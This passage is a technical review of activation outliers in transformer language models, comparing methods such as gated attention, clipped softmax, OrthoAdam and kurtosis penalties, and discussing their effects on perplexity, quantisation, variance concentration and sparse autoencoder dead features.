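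The block has no gate to rescale a whole vector by a different amount for each token, so it should have done worse if training required outliers for that purpose. Training did become unstable without control of the attention scores. This fits Qiu and colleagues' finding that clipping is dangerous mainly when attention has no gate, but it suggests that the essential function of normalisation is in attention, not in the residual stream as a whole.

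He and colleagues offer another reason why normalisation and outliers go together. Let X be a matrix with n rows for tokens and d columns for coordinates, scaled so that its average squared entry is 1. Then

n²d·Kurt(X) + Σᵢ≠ⱼ (XᵀX)ᵢⱼ² = Σₐ,ᵦ (XXᵀ)ₐᵦ².

The right side measures how similar the tokens' vectors are. If the vectors all have the same length, it equals nd² when they are perpendicular and n²d² when they are identical. As the vectors become more similar, either kurtosis or the correlations between coordinates must therefore rise. In the 1.2-billion-parameter model, the layer with a kurtosis above 1,000 also had an average similarity above 0.8.

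The equation doesn't show whether token similarity or the large coordinate comes first, because a large coordinate shared by all tokens would itself make them similar. A rotation leaves the right side unchanged but can move the excess on the left from kurtosis to correlations. Similar tokens therefore imply a large shared direction, but something else, possibly the optimiser, has to align it with a coordinate.

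### How the other two explanations fare

For attention, the no-op explanation and the rescaling view make much the same prediction, that heads should do worse if they lose their sinks and have no gate. The no-op explanation does not account for the outliers that remain when heads already have gates. In Qiu and colleagues' 2-billion-parameter model, attention gates reduced the largest activation from 6,000 to 2,800, and adding gates after normalisation reduced it further to 430. Since the attention gates already let heads contribute nothing, the second reduction needs another explanation.

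In *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining*, Dong, Fan and colleagues (2026) traced outliers to particular components. They trained models in NVFP4, a 4-bit number format from Nvidia, and compared Qwen3-1.7B, which uses softmax attention, with GLA-1.3B, which uses gated linear attention.

| Component | What happened during training | Proposed cause |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | The largest score rose from 4 to 10 and attention became more concentrated | Near-zero weights require large gaps between scores |
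| Gates in linear attention | Inputs to the gates ranged from about −120 to 80 | Fully erasing or keeping the running summary requires extreme inputs |
| SwiGLU feed-forward layers | The weights of the two multiplied maps became more closely aligned, especially in Qwen | Aligned maps approximately square their input |

The softmax result supports the no-op explanation, but linear attention also had outliers. They were milder across whole matrices, though sharp spikes remained within 16-by-16 blocks of values. A gate can also produce large values, so using one as an explicit substitute may not remove outliers from every part of the network.

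The feed-forward result agrees with Sun and colleagues' account of massive activations. The cause of the alignment is less certain. Dong and colleagues attribute it to long training with weight decay. But when Sun and colleagues turned weight decay off, the largest activation rose from 3,818 to 12,275, so massive activations don't require weight decay.

Dong and colleagues also tracked outliers during training. Large values moved between coordinates early on, then settled in a few fixed ones, which made them easier to correct. The researchers added back the rounding errors in those coordinates and kept the most sensitive operations in 16 bits, which reduced the gap in loss between 4-bit and 16-bit training from 0.94% to 0.59%. The Adam explanation predicts that outliers will favour individual coordinates, but all of these models used AdamW, so comparing them cannot test that explanation.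 The researchers also describe their evidence for the sources of outliers as largely correlational.

Changing the optimiser tests the Adam explanation directly. If Adam causes outliers, a different optimiser should remove them with no loss of performance, even without a substitute for rescaling. The SOAP optimiser came close to this in a small model with ordinary attention and normalisation. In experiments by He and colleagues, combining SOAP with the Outlier Protected block lowered kurtosis further, from 5.1 to 1.2. This combination had a perplexity of 14.71, which rose only to 14.87 at 8 bits.

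These results do not necessarily contradict the rescaling view, because RMSNorm's scaling depends only on a vector's length. A large component spread over all 2,048 coordinates raises the root mean square as much as one of the same length on a single coordinate, and the next weight matrix can give its direction little weight just as easily. A model trained with SOAP or OrthoAdam could therefore still use a large component to rescale the others, and kurtosis would not detect it. The two explanations would then be compatible, with rescaling accounting for the large component and Adam for its position on a single coordinate.

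## Whether preventing outliers costs performance

In most published comparisons, preventing outliers does not make the model worse. It should do so if outliers help a model rescale its activations and nothing else takes over that function. The table gives the change in perplexity at full precision for the main methods, each measured against the closest comparable model from the same researchers. Negative numbers are improvements.

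| Method | Model | Training tokens | Change in perplexity | Added parameters or compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped softmax | BERT-base, 109M | Books and Wikipedia | −1.8% | None |
| Clipped softmax | OPT-125M | 12 billion | +2.8% (+2.1% against a model with the same weight decay) | None |
| One gate per head | OPT-1.3B | 13 billion | +0.7% | Under 0.01% more parameters |
| Elementwise gate | Mixture of experts, 15B | 400 billion | −4.4% | 1.3% more parameters |
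| Elementwise gate | Dense, 1.7B | 3.5 trillion | −0.8% | None (narrower feed-forward layers) |
| OrthoAdam and softmax-1 | GPT-2 design, 1.4B | 79 billion | −0.8% | No slowdown at this size, 9 to 20% in smaller models |
| SOAP | OPT-125M | 12 billion | −3.9% | Nearly three times Adam's memory |
| Outlier-Safe Pre-Training | 1.4B | 100 billion | −1.8% | About 2% slower |
| Outlier Protected block | 7B | 6 billion | About 0 | Removes normalisation layers |
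| GatedNorm | 2B, with attention gates | 120 billion | −0.6% | 0.2% more parameters, about 5% slower |

These rows can't be used to rank the methods, because the tasks and baselines differ. BERT is trained to predict hidden words from the text on both sides, which is a different task from OPT's. GatedNorm's improvement is measured against a model that already has attention gates, and SOAP's gain over AdamW falls from 3.9% to 2.6% when AdamW uses a larger ε. The learning rate can also affect performance more than the method does, and may be why Dynamic Tanh did much worse than RMSNorm in Qiu and colleagues' tests but not in Sun and colleagues'. Changes below 1% are hard to tell from chance, since the standard deviation between two runs of the ordinary OPT-125M was 0.3%.

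### Clipped softmax on shorter texts

Preventing outliers can improve perplexity on text of the training length but worsen performance on other tasks. Liao and Monz (2024), in *Is It a Free Lunch for Removing Outliers during Pretraining?*, trained BERT-base from scratch with ordinary and with clipped softmax. Clipping improved perplexity from 4.71 to 4.51. They then fine-tuned both models on GLUE, a set of English comprehension tasks, and the clipped model's average score was 68.2, against 81.7 for the ordinary one. With clipping, accuracy at judging the sentiment of film reviews fell only from 93.1% to 90.8%, but the correlation with human ratings of how similar two sentences are fell from 85.3 to 41.8.

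Liao and Monz attribute the problem to the length of the text. They set γ to −3.2/128, or −0.025, which turns every attention weight below 0.024 into zero. A head that spreads its attention evenly therefore outputs zero on a 128-token text, but not on a much shorter one.

| Tokens in the text | Even weight per token | Weight after clipping | Total after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.0078 | 0 | 0 |
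| 64 | 0.0156 | 0 | 0 |
| 32 | 0.0313 | 0.0070 | 0.225 |
| 16 | 0.0625 | 0.0391 | 0.625 |

Tests on Wikipedia text of different lengths support this explanation. At 128 tokens, the clipped BERT-base guessed 69.0% of hidden words correctly, against 68.4% for the ordinary model. The two did equally well at 64 tokens, but at 32 the clipped model got 57.0% and the ordinary model 59.4%. For a smaller BERT trained on 256-token sequences, the gap at 32 tokens was wider, with 48.0% for the clipped model and 52.6% for the ordinary one.

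The proposed fix, normalised clipped softmax, makes γ depend on the length T of the text:

γ = (β − 1)/(T − 1), with ζ = 1 and β = −2.175 for BERT.

At 128 tokens γ is still −0.025, but at 32 tokens it is −0.102 and the threshold rises to 0.093. With this formula, evenly spread attention gives zero at every length above one token. Liao and Monz introduce β as the sum of the weights when none is clipped, which cannot be literally true here because β is −2.175 and weights between 0 and 1 cannot have a negative sum. The formula still raises the threshold for shorter sequences, as it should.

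Normalising raised the GLUE average to 73.8, recovering 5.6 of the 13.5 lost points, so text length seems to explain only part of the loss. Fine-tuning itself may also be harder for a clipped model, though Liao and Monz did not test this. A head whose weights are all zero receives no gradient through its attention scores, so training on a new task may be unable to reactivate it.

In a model like OPT, the length problem arises even during training, because each token attends only to the tokens up to its own position. With the γ that Bondarenko and colleagues chose for texts of 512 tokens (about −0.023), evenly spread attention is clipped to zero only from the 44th position onwards. Liao and Monz think this is the main reason clipped softmax failed in OPT. Their version uses each token's position as T. With it, OPT-125M reached a perplexity of 15.86, compared with 15.84 for ordinary softmax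 and 16.29 for plain clipping. They took the last two figures from Bondarenko's paper instead of retraining those models.

The normalised version barely reduces OPT's performance, but it also does little to prevent outliers. For OPT, β was set to 0.9, so a head that spreads its attention evenly keeps 90% of it. Kurtosis fell only from 1,778 to 1,105, and the largest magnitude from 340 to 241. The method still helped at 8 bits, lowering perplexity from 21.2 to 18.3. With 350 million parameters, though, the 8-bit model did much worse than an ordinary one.

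BERT-large had few outliers even without a special method to prevent them. Liao and Monz were surprised that its kurtosis was only 285, compared with 3,932 for BERT-base. They had trained it at a learning rate of 0.0001 instead of 0.0007 to keep it stable, and He and colleagues found that lower rates reduce outliers. The low rate may have hurt performance, since BERT-large had a higher perplexity than the smaller BERT-base, at 4.84 against 4.71.

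### Whether rotated coordinates slow Adam down

Kaul and colleagues claim that OrthoAdam removes outliers without loss of performance. OrthoAdam runs Adam in randomly rotated coordinates, and two studies found that Adam trains transformers more slowly in such coordinates, which casts doubt on the claim.

*Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* reports experiments on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters and a vision transformer with 22 million. The researchers rotated the gradients as OrthoAdam does, but varied which weights the rotation mixed.

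| Rotation | Weights it mixes | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Output-wise | Those leading to the same output coordinate | No significant harm, slight gain in GPT-2 |
| Input-wise | Those leaving the same input coordinate | Some slowdown |
| Layer-wise | All those in one layer | More slowdown |
| Global | All those in the model | 16% slower in GPT-2, 96% slower in the vision transformer |

Random rotations can slow training with Adam by mixing weights whose gradients differ in size. Suppose one weight has gradients of about 1 and another has gradients of about 0.01. Adam divides each gradient by its typical size, so both weights take full steps. After a 45-degree rotation, both coordinates have gradients of about 0.7, nearly all of which comes from the first weight. Adam then divides both by 0.7, so the second weight moves only a hundredth as far as the first. Consistent with this,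 Adam's running averages of squared gradients in GPT-2 were much closer to one another after a global rotation. ResNet-50, an image classifier without attention, hardly slowed down under any rotation, so the effect depends on the architecture.

Within GPT-2, rotating the embedding table did the most harm, followed by rotating the matrices that produce attention values. The paper tentatively attributes the harm from rotating the embedding table to token frequency. Each row of the table belongs to one token, so rotating the whole table mixes the rows of common and rare tokens. Rotating within each row did no noticeable harm.

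Some rotations speed Adam up. GPT-2 trained faster than with ordinary Adam when the researchers derived the rotation from the gradient's singular vectors and updated it every few hundred steps. SOAP also takes its rotation from the gradients, which may be why it learned faster than AdamW in He and colleagues' tests while OrthoAdam did not.

In *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity*, Xie, Mohamadi and Li (2024) also found that a global rotation slows Adam in GPT-2. Rotated Adam was slower even than AdaSGD, which divides the whole gradient by a single running average and is therefore rotation-equivariant. Raising the peak learning rate from 0.0006 to 0.0018 improved ordinary Adam, made rotated Adam worse and caused AdaSGD to fail. A rotation may therefore hurt performance more at the high learning rates that speed up ordinary training.

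To explain the slowdown, Xie and colleagues add up the absolute values of all the second derivatives of the loss. This sum depends on the coordinates, and their bound on Adam's convergence gets worse as the sum grows. In GPT-2, the sum was about six times as large for rotated Adam as for ordinary Adam. It can't fully explain the slowdown, because the output-wise rotations in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* also increased the sum, yet GPT-2 trained slightly better with them.

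Most of the conflict with Kaul and colleagues disappears once the results are converted to the same units. The two rotation studies compare speed, whereas Kaul's group compares perplexity after a fixed number of steps. When the group trained 130-million-parameter GPT-2 models with Adam and softmax-1 for eight times as many steps, perplexity fell from 26.6 to 22.7. If perplexity falls as a power of the number of steps, a 16% slowdown would raise it by only about 1.1%.

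Differences of about that size are present in Kaul's results, as the perplexities of models that differ only in the optimiser show.

| Model | Softmax | Adam | OrthoAdam |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design, 60M | Ordinary | 31.9 | 32.4 |
| GPT-2 design, 60M | Softmax-1 | 31.6 | 31.8 |
| GPT-2 design, 130M | Ordinary | 22.9 | 23.1 |
| GPT-2 design, 130M | Softmax-1 | 22.7 | 22.8 |
| Llama 2 design, 130M | Ordinary | 17.4 | 17.4 |
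| Llama 2 design, 130M | Softmax-1 | 17.2 | 17.3 |

OrthoAdam is slightly worse in five of the six pairs, by up to 1.6%, and equal in the other. Models with both changes match ordinary ones because softmax-1 improves performance about as much as OrthoAdam reduces it. A small loss also makes sense because OrthoAdam draws a separate rotation for each weight matrix, which resembles the layer-wise tests more than the global ones. So OrthoAdam probably makes language models of this size slightly worse. At 350 million and 1.4 billion parameters, Kaul's group reports results only for the two changes combined, and the vision transformer result suggests that the loss could be much larger elsewhere.

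A rotation that doesn't hurt performance might not prevent outliers, and neither rotation study measured outliers. An output-wise rotation mixes the residual stream's coordinates in matrices that read from the stream, but keeps them separate in matrices that write to it, because each output of those matrices is one coordinate of the stream. Adam could therefore still favour some coordinates.

### Penalising kurtosis directly

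Changing the softmax or the optimiser affects more than outliers, so it is hard to tell how much preventing outliers itself affects performance. Penalising outliers during training tests this more directly. Nrusimha, Mishra and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Impact of Outlier Channels for Language Model Quantization*, added the kurtosis of each linear layer's output, multiplied by 0.00001, to the training loss. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on 20 billion tokens. The table shows perplexity on web text (C4) and on the Penn Treebank (PTB), an older collection of mainly newspaper text. The last column also uses 4-bit weights.

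| Training | C4 | PTB | C4 with 4-bit activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.57 | 25.70 | About 113,000 |
| Activations clamped to a fixed range | 23.73 | 26.38 | 378 |
| Kurtosis penalty | 23.72 | 26.28 | 8,720 |

The penalty raised perplexity by 0.6% on C4 and 2.3% on PTB. Clipping the residual stream at 1,000 in Qiu and colleagues' model with ordinary attention also reduced performance by about 0.6%. These declines are small, but the penalty did not eliminate outliers. With 4-bit activations, perplexity still rose to 8,720, which suggests that large outliers remained in the layers' inputs. The penalty acted only on the outputs of linear layers, and Nrusimha and colleagues had found most outliers in layers that take the residual stream as input. The experiment therefore measures how partial suppression affects performance, and complete suppression could reduce it more.

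The kurtosis penalty did improve models that Nrusimha and colleagues trained with each layer's inputs clipped at learned limits and rounded to 4 bits throughout training. It lowered their perplexity from 24.30 to 24.10 on C4 and from 26.72 to 26.11 on PTB. With or without the penalty, these models were still worse than those trained ordinarily at 16 bits.

Intervening late seems to hurt performance more. At 300 million parameters, a model trained with rounding and the penalty from the start, with 4-bit weights and activations, had a perplexity 5.5% higher than the ordinary 16-bit model. Fine-tuning the finished ordinary model with rounding for 1 billion tokens left a gap of 16%. More fine-tuning did not help, because it was hard to clip the model's existing outliers without losing accuracy. Outliers had appeared early in the researchers' own training runs.

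### What explains the gains from gates

Gated attention often improves perplexity, which could mean that outliers hurt performance. Bondarenko and colleagues suggest that the gate helps by making no-ops easier to learn, but they are cautious about the gain, which did not appear with every setting. In their larger models, the gate lowered perplexity from 13.19 to 13.01 in OPT-350M but raised it from 12.13 to 12.21 in OPT-1.3B, although it cut outliers sharply in both.

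In Qiu and colleagues' mixture-of-experts model, extra parameters could account for about a quarter of the gain from the best gate, and nonlinearity for nearly half. They also report that gated models tolerate higher learning rates. This tolerance could improve results when researchers tune the rate separately for each model, but it can't explain why a gated model outperforms an ungated one trained at the same rate.

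The remaining gain could come from the ability to do nothing or from the absence of outliers, and the experiments with attention gates do not separate the two explanations. Smaller outliers did not reliably come with lower perplexity across the gates that Qiu and colleagues tried. The model with a gate on the values had much smaller outliers than the model with one gate shared by all heads, but slightly higher perplexity.

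The best evidence comes from the version of GatedNorm with one gate value for the whole vector. It cut outliers sharply but barely changed the loss, so reducing outliers in that model neither hurt nor helped performance much at full precision.

### Use in released models

Developers of large models have adopted several of these changes. Among models released in 2025, GPT-OSS has learned sinks, Kimi K2 was trained with a variant of Muon, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next gates the output of its softmax attention layers.

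Their adoption shows that the developers found the drawbacks acceptable at a scale far beyond that of most of the experiments above. The developers may not have been trying to prevent outliers, because gates can lower perplexity for other reasons and Muon's main purpose is faster training. Their adoption also doesn't show that a large model can do without outliers without losing performance, since GPT-OSS still has outlier dimensions and models trained with Muon may have them too.

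## Whether the activations become more uniform or the large direction only moves

Most of the evidence that preventive methods work is lower kurtosis or smaller maximum activations. Both measures depend on the coordinates used for the residual stream. Low values show that no single coordinate stands out, but a direction spread over many coordinates could still dominate. This matters for interpretability because cosine similarity, distance and variance depend only on lengths and angles, so such a direction would affect them as much as a single large coordinate would.

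### Two meanings of uniform

Suppose each token's vector has 1,000 coordinates of normally distributed noise with a variance of 1, and one coordinate also has an extra value of 100 on every token. The vector's kurtosis is about 825. A random rotation spreads the 100 over all the coordinates, shifting a typical one by about 3 (100/√1,000), and the kurtosis falls to about 3. The large component is still there, but it no longer lies along a single coordinate. The vector's length stays at about 105 and the cosine similarity between two tokens at about 0.91, nearly all of it due to the component they share, so the tokens are no easier to tell apart.

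Now suppose the extra value is 1,000, but only one token in 100 has it. The variance along that direction is 0.01 × 0.99 × 1,000² = 9,900, plus 1 from the noise, while the other 999 directions have a total variance of 999. So that direction accounts for about 91% of the total variance, whichever coordinates we use.

| Activations | Kurtosis, averaged token by token | Kurtosis after a random rotation | PC1 share | Share of the largest direction without subtracting the mean | Outlier severity s |
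|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 3 | 3 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0 |
| Extra 100 on every token | 825 | 3 | 0.1% | 91% | 3.2 |
| Extra 1,000 on one token in 100 | 13 | 3 | 91% | 91% | 0.1 |

PC1 share misses the first kind of outlier because a constant value adds to the mean but not to the variance. If the value varied around 100 with a standard deviation of 50, PC1 share would be 71%. Outlier severity misses the second kind. To show that no direction stands out, researchers need to report either both measures or the largest direction's share, calculated without subtracting the mean.

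### Rotating a finished model

*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) removes coordinate outliers from trained models with the kind of rotation that Elhage and colleagues used to test the architecture's symmetry. It merges the learned normalisation scales into the weight matrices, then rotates these matrices by a random orthogonal matrix Q whose entries all have the same absolute value. Some rotations inside the attention and feed-forward layers cannot be merged into the weights, so the model performs them as it runs.

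Q spreads a large value evenly across all coordinates because its entries have equal magnitude. LLaMA2-7B has 4,096 coordinates, so a lone value of 2,600 becomes 4,096 values of magnitude about 41. At the input to the tenth layer's feed-forward block, Ashkboos and colleagues found obvious outliers before the rotation and none after it. Quantising the rotated LLaMA2-70B to 4 bits raised its perplexity by at most 0.47.

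Apart from rounding, the rotated model computes the same function as before. Its PC1 share, outlier severity (computed on the residual stream itself) and cosine similarities between tokens are also unchanged. A kurtosis near 3 after training with OrthoAdam therefore does not show that the dominant direction is gone, because QuaRot can produce similar values in a model that still has one.

### How much variance the largest direction holds

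Delisle and Tan found PC1 shares of 70 to 99.9% in the middle layers of ten models, so dominant directions are common in ordinary models. To find out which tokens are responsible, they recalculated the share without the first position and without special tokens, such as the marker that some models add at the start of a text. The texts had up to 128 tokens.

| Model | PC1 share, all tokens | PC1 share without the first position and special tokens |
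|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no start marker | 98.2% | 91.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 14.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, no start marker | 8.8% | 8.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

In GPT-2, one token per text accounts for nearly all of the largest direction's dominance. Without that token, the direction's share falls to 3.9%. This is still about 30 times what each of the 768 directions would hold if all were equal, but some inequality is expected in a trained model. In Gemma-2-2B, including the start marker raises the share from 9% to 77%. Llama-3.1-8B is different because, when it runs without its start marker, the dominant direction remains even after the first position is excluded.

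The high shares that remain in Pythia and Qwen could still come from very few tokens. In the example above, one token in 1,000 with a value of 10,000 would produce a PC1 share of 99%. A test on Qwen3-8B, a later model in the Qwen series, supports this. When Delisle and Tan removed the 0.8% of tokens whose vectors were more than five times the median length, PC1 share fell from 99.7% to 2.9% at layer 7 and from 99.1% to 2.5% at layer 18. In texts of 128 tokens, 0.8% is about one token per text.

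If a fixed number of tokens per text causes PC1's dominance, its share of the variance should fall in longer texts, where those tokens are a smaller fraction of the total. In Pythia-160M, the share was 88% with 128-token texts, 67% with 512 and 33% with 2,049. The ratio of variance along PC1 to all other variance was therefore 7.1, 2.0 and 0.49, falling roughly fourfold each time the text became four times as long, as it would with a fixed number of extreme tokens. PC1 shares from different papers are therefore comparable only if the texts had similar lengths.

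PC1 share also depends on the layer. In Pythia-1.4B, it was 94% at layer 3 and 93% at layer 12 but only 11% at the last layer. Measuring only the last layer could therefore miss a direction that dominates most of the earlier layers.

### Massive activations and compressed representations

In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) connect massive activations to the older observation that activations in a model's middle layers seem to occupy few directions. They put all of a text's token vectors into a matrix, without subtracting the mean, and calculate its singular values. Each direction's share is its squared singular value divided by the sum of all the squares. The entropy of these shares is low when a few directions dominate.

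Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of the others. Let α, between 0 and 1, measure how closely the others line up with the first. Then the largest singular value σ₁ satisfies

σ₁² ≥ M + αR.

The squared projections of all tokens onto the first token's direction sum to M + αR, and σ₁² is the largest such sum for any direction. The largest direction therefore accounts for at least (M + αR)/(M + R) of the total. In a 100-token version of the second example, M is about 1,001,000 and R is about 99,000, so the bound is 91% even if α is zero.

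Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that in six models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters, the entropy of the activations fell at the layers where the first token's vector suddenly grew, with a correlation of about −0.9 between the two changes. They then removed the first feed-forward layer's contribution to the first token in LLaMA3-8B. The token's vector stayed within twice the length of the others, attention sinks disappeared, and entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. They call the entropy normalised but report it in bits, so it is hard to tell how concentrated the activations still were.

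They interpret the low entropy as a phase in which the model compresses information. The theorem supports a weaker conclusion, because one very long vector lowers the entropy of the whole matrix no matter how varied the other tokens are. The GPT-2 and Llama figures above suggest that the other tokens remain varied, since the largest direction among them holds only 3 to 4% of their variance. Removing a massive activation may therefore make the activations look far more uniform while changing little about most tokens.

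*How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) found that at the most compressed layers of Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B, attention raised the effective rank of the activations by 5% on average and feed-forward layers lowered it by 7%. This suggests that feed-forward layers compress the activations, which fits the finding that they create massive activations, but the effects are small and have wide confidence intervals.

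### Checking whether vectors became shorter

Few studies of preventive methods report PC1 share or outlier severity, but their maximum activations can sometimes rule out rotation alone. A vector whose largest coordinate has size A has length at least A, and rotation preserves that length. After any rotation, at least one of its d coordinates must therefore have size A/√d or more. If the new maximum is smaller than that, the longest vectors became shorter.

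The table applies this test to results from earlier sections. The BERT and OPT figures are for attention layer outputs, and the rest are for the residual stream.

| Change | Model | Largest value before | Lowest maximum a rotation could give | Largest value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped softmax | BERT-base | 735 | 26.5 | 20 |
| One gate per head | OPT-125M | 340 | 12.3 | 36 |
| OrthoAdam instead of Adam, both with softmax-1 | GPT-2 design, 130M | 432 | 15.6 | 43.5 |
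| OrthoAdam and softmax-1, first token | GPT-2 design, 350M | 40,196 | 1,256 | 388 |
| OrthoAdam and softmax-1, other tokens | GPT-2 design, 350M | 3,801 | 119 | 333 |
| OrthoAdam and softmax-1, first token | GPT-2 design, 1.4B | 56,798 | 1,255 | 182 |
| OrthoAdam and softmax-1, other tokens | GPT-2 design, 1.4B | 7,051 | 156 | 132 |
| GatedNorm | 2B, with attention gates | 2,800 | 62 | 430 |
| Clipping at 10 | 2B, with attention gates | 2,800 | 62 | 10 |

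In five of the nine rows, the last figure is lower than any rotation could produce, so the vectors must have become shorter. In the other four rows, the figure doesn't show whether they did. Shorter vectors are not necessarily more uniform, because every component may have shrunk by the same factor.

### What is known about each method

In the 130-million-parameter test, OrthoAdam may only have moved the large direction. A random rotation of the Adam model would spread its value of 432 across 768 normally distributed entries with a standard deviation of 15.6, and the largest would be about 50. The OrthoAdam model's largest value was 43.5, so the tenfold reduction is about what one would get by training with Adam and rotating the finished model. The kurtosis of 3.0 fits this explanation equally well.

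The largest model trained by Kaul and colleagues gives better evidence that a large direction disappeared. With both OrthoAdam and softmax-1, the largest activation was 182 for the first token and 132 for other tokens, and the kurtosis was about 3 for both. Their vectors must therefore have had similar lengths, with the first token's perhaps 1.4 times as long. At the training length of 256 tokens, the first token contributes less than 1% of the total squared length. That is too little to produce the kind of dominant direction that Delisle and Tan found in GPT-2, but a large component shared by all tokens could remain.

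Softmax-1 probably accounts for most of the change in the first token. In the 130-million-parameter GPT-2 model, it removed most of the difference between that token and the others, whereas OrthoAdam alone left the first token's largest activation about ten times as large as that of the others. Kaul and colleagues do not report PC1 shares or the length of the mean vector for these models, so it is unclear what happened to the direction that other tokens share.

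Gated attention has the most direct evidence on spectra. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (Kim, Shin and Park, 2026) compared attention outputs immediately before and after the gate in a gated Qwen model with about 1 billion parameters. It used the eigenvalues of the covariance between tokens to measure how much variance lay above the largest eigenvalue that random noise would produce. The gate reduced this excess and raised the effective rank. Directions aligned with attention sinks kept 74% of their covariance, while weakly aligned ones kept 94.5%. Replacing the separate gates for each coordinate with their average changed these figures to 96% and 99%, so most of the selective effect came from treating coordinates differently.

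This evidence comes from one step of one model. Kim and colleagues also scaled every coordinate to the same variance before their main comparison, which removes outlier dimensions along with other differences in size between coordinates. Their measurements during training address the question more directly. The first token came to dominate the representations of models without gates, but much less so in gated models. It is still unknown how much of the variance in a gated model's residual stream lies along the largest direction in the middle layers.

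Clipped softmax made the longest attention outputs in BERT shorter, but Bondarenko and colleagues report only maxima and kurtosis, and neither would reveal a large direction shared by all tokens.

He and colleagues' equation relating kurtosis to the similarity between tokens could show whether SOAP and the Outlier Protected block make the activations more uniform or only move the large direction. The right side of the equation equals the sum of the fourth powers of the singular values. Rotation doesn't change this sum, but it rises when one direction dominates. If SOAP lowers kurtosis but not the sum, the large direction has only moved away from the coordinates. They report a kurtosis of 5.1 for SOAP, which is compatible with either outcome.

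In one experiment, Muon alone gave GPT-2 Medium a higher effective rank than Adam did. In separate tests by Park and colleagues, however, it left most of the kurtosis in place. Their full recipe removed the outlier coordinates from a different model, but they did not publish that model's spectrum.

If the rescaling view is right, changes to normalisation are the most likely to remove the large direction itself, because GatedNorm, unlike a new optimiser, takes over that direction's function. GatedNorm's published maximum of 430 is too high to confirm this. Clipping at 10 shortened the longest vectors to at most 10 × √2,048, or about 450.

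Attention residuals, a newer design, limit vector length by replacing the residual stream's running sum with a weighted average of earlier outputs. An average cannot be longer than the longest vector in it. In a small pilot experiment in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), this change cut the mean largest value from 97.9 to 38.9, while the weight on attention sinks rose slightly. The limit on length holds in any coordinate system, but all tokens can still share a direction.

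### Special directions that follow content

Even a model with no unusual coordinates and no dominant direction could have some directions that behave differently from the rest. Guda argues for one such case in an informal 2026 LessWrong post, starting from the direction that the model's output layer associates with the token it is about to predict. This direction changes with the text, unlike the fixed coordinates that Elhage and colleagues attributed to Adam.

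Guda removed the predicted token's direction from the activations and ranked the remaining directions by how much they varied between prompts. On a set of closely controlled questions, the top-ranked group had an effective dimension of about 4 in ten instruction-tuned models, and this number was no higher in wider models. Guda then applied a fixed rotation to this group while the models generated text, which changed the first new token for 64% of prompts. When Guda rotated 12 random directions instead, the text first changed after about 23 tokens on average.

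These results are weaker evidence than they seem. The leading group varies the most by construction, so scrambling it disturbs the activations more than scrambling random directions does. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are typically within about a degree of perpendicular. The predicted token's direction lies 84 to 87 degrees from the main axes of variation, which Guda finds striking, but this is only slightly closer to those axes than chance would suggest. The post compares its ordering with ordinary principal components, but not with an ordering built around another token's direction, which would show whether the predicted token is special.

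## Whether models without outliers are easier to decompose

There appears to be no published test of whether a language model trained without outliers is easier to decompose than a matched ordinary one. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has to reconstruct a large direction even when that direction is spread over many coordinates. A large mean can leave many of the SAE's features dead, and a dominant first principal component can make its most important features differ between training runs. Both problems are reasons to want models without outliers, but simple changes to the SAE fix most of the damage.

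### How a large mean kills features

For each feature, an SAE computes a score w·x, where x is the activation and w is the feature's vector of encoder weights. The feature can fire only if the score is positive. Simon and colleagues split the activation into its mean μ and the rest:

w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ).

The term w·μ shifts a feature's score by the same amount for every token, and only the other term depends on the text. Suppose one coordinate is always about 1,000 and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A feature with a weight of −0.01 on the large coordinate starts with a score of about −10, and the other coordinates typically move that score by about 1. Almost no token can make the feature fire, so it is dead before training begins.

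At that point w is a random vector of length 1. In d dimensions, the product of such a vector with a fixed vector is roughly normally distributed, with a standard deviation equal to the fixed vector's length divided by √d. The shifts of different features therefore have a standard deviation of ‖μ‖/√d. By the same argument, the part of a feature's score that varies between tokens has a standard deviation of about ‖σ‖/√d. In a sample of 100,000 tokens, we expect only one to exceed 4.26 standard deviations, so a feature is dead if its shift is below −4.26‖σ‖/√d. The fraction of features with such a low shift is

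Φ(−4.26‖σ‖/‖μ‖) = Φ(−4.26/s),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and s is outlier severity. The number of dimensions cancels out.

In a TopK SAE, a feature with a positive score can still be dead if its score is never among the k highest. When s is large, the features with the largest positive shifts are among the k highest on nearly every token. With 8,192 features and k = 64, the fraction of features that are never among them is about Φ(2.42 − 4.26/s), though this approximation is good only when s is above about 3.

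| Outlier severity s | Features whose score is never positive | Features never among the top 64 of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | Approximation unreliable |
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 20 | 42% | 99% |

The first fraction approaches 50% as s grows, because half of all random vectors point away from the mean.

Only the lengths of μ and σ matter in these formulas. One coordinate with a mean of 1,000 produces as many dead features as ten coordinates with means of 316 each. A training method that lowers kurtosis only by spreading the mean over more coordinates would therefore not reduce the number of dead features.

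Simon and colleagues compared s with the share of dead features at the start of training across 454 model-layer pairs from 19 models of text, images, proteins and genomes. The rank correlation was 0.82 for features whose score is never positive and 0.89 for features that never reach the top k. The first formula overestimates the share of dead features in some layers because real activations can have heavier tails than a normal distribution, so a rare extreme token can activate a feature that would otherwise be dead.

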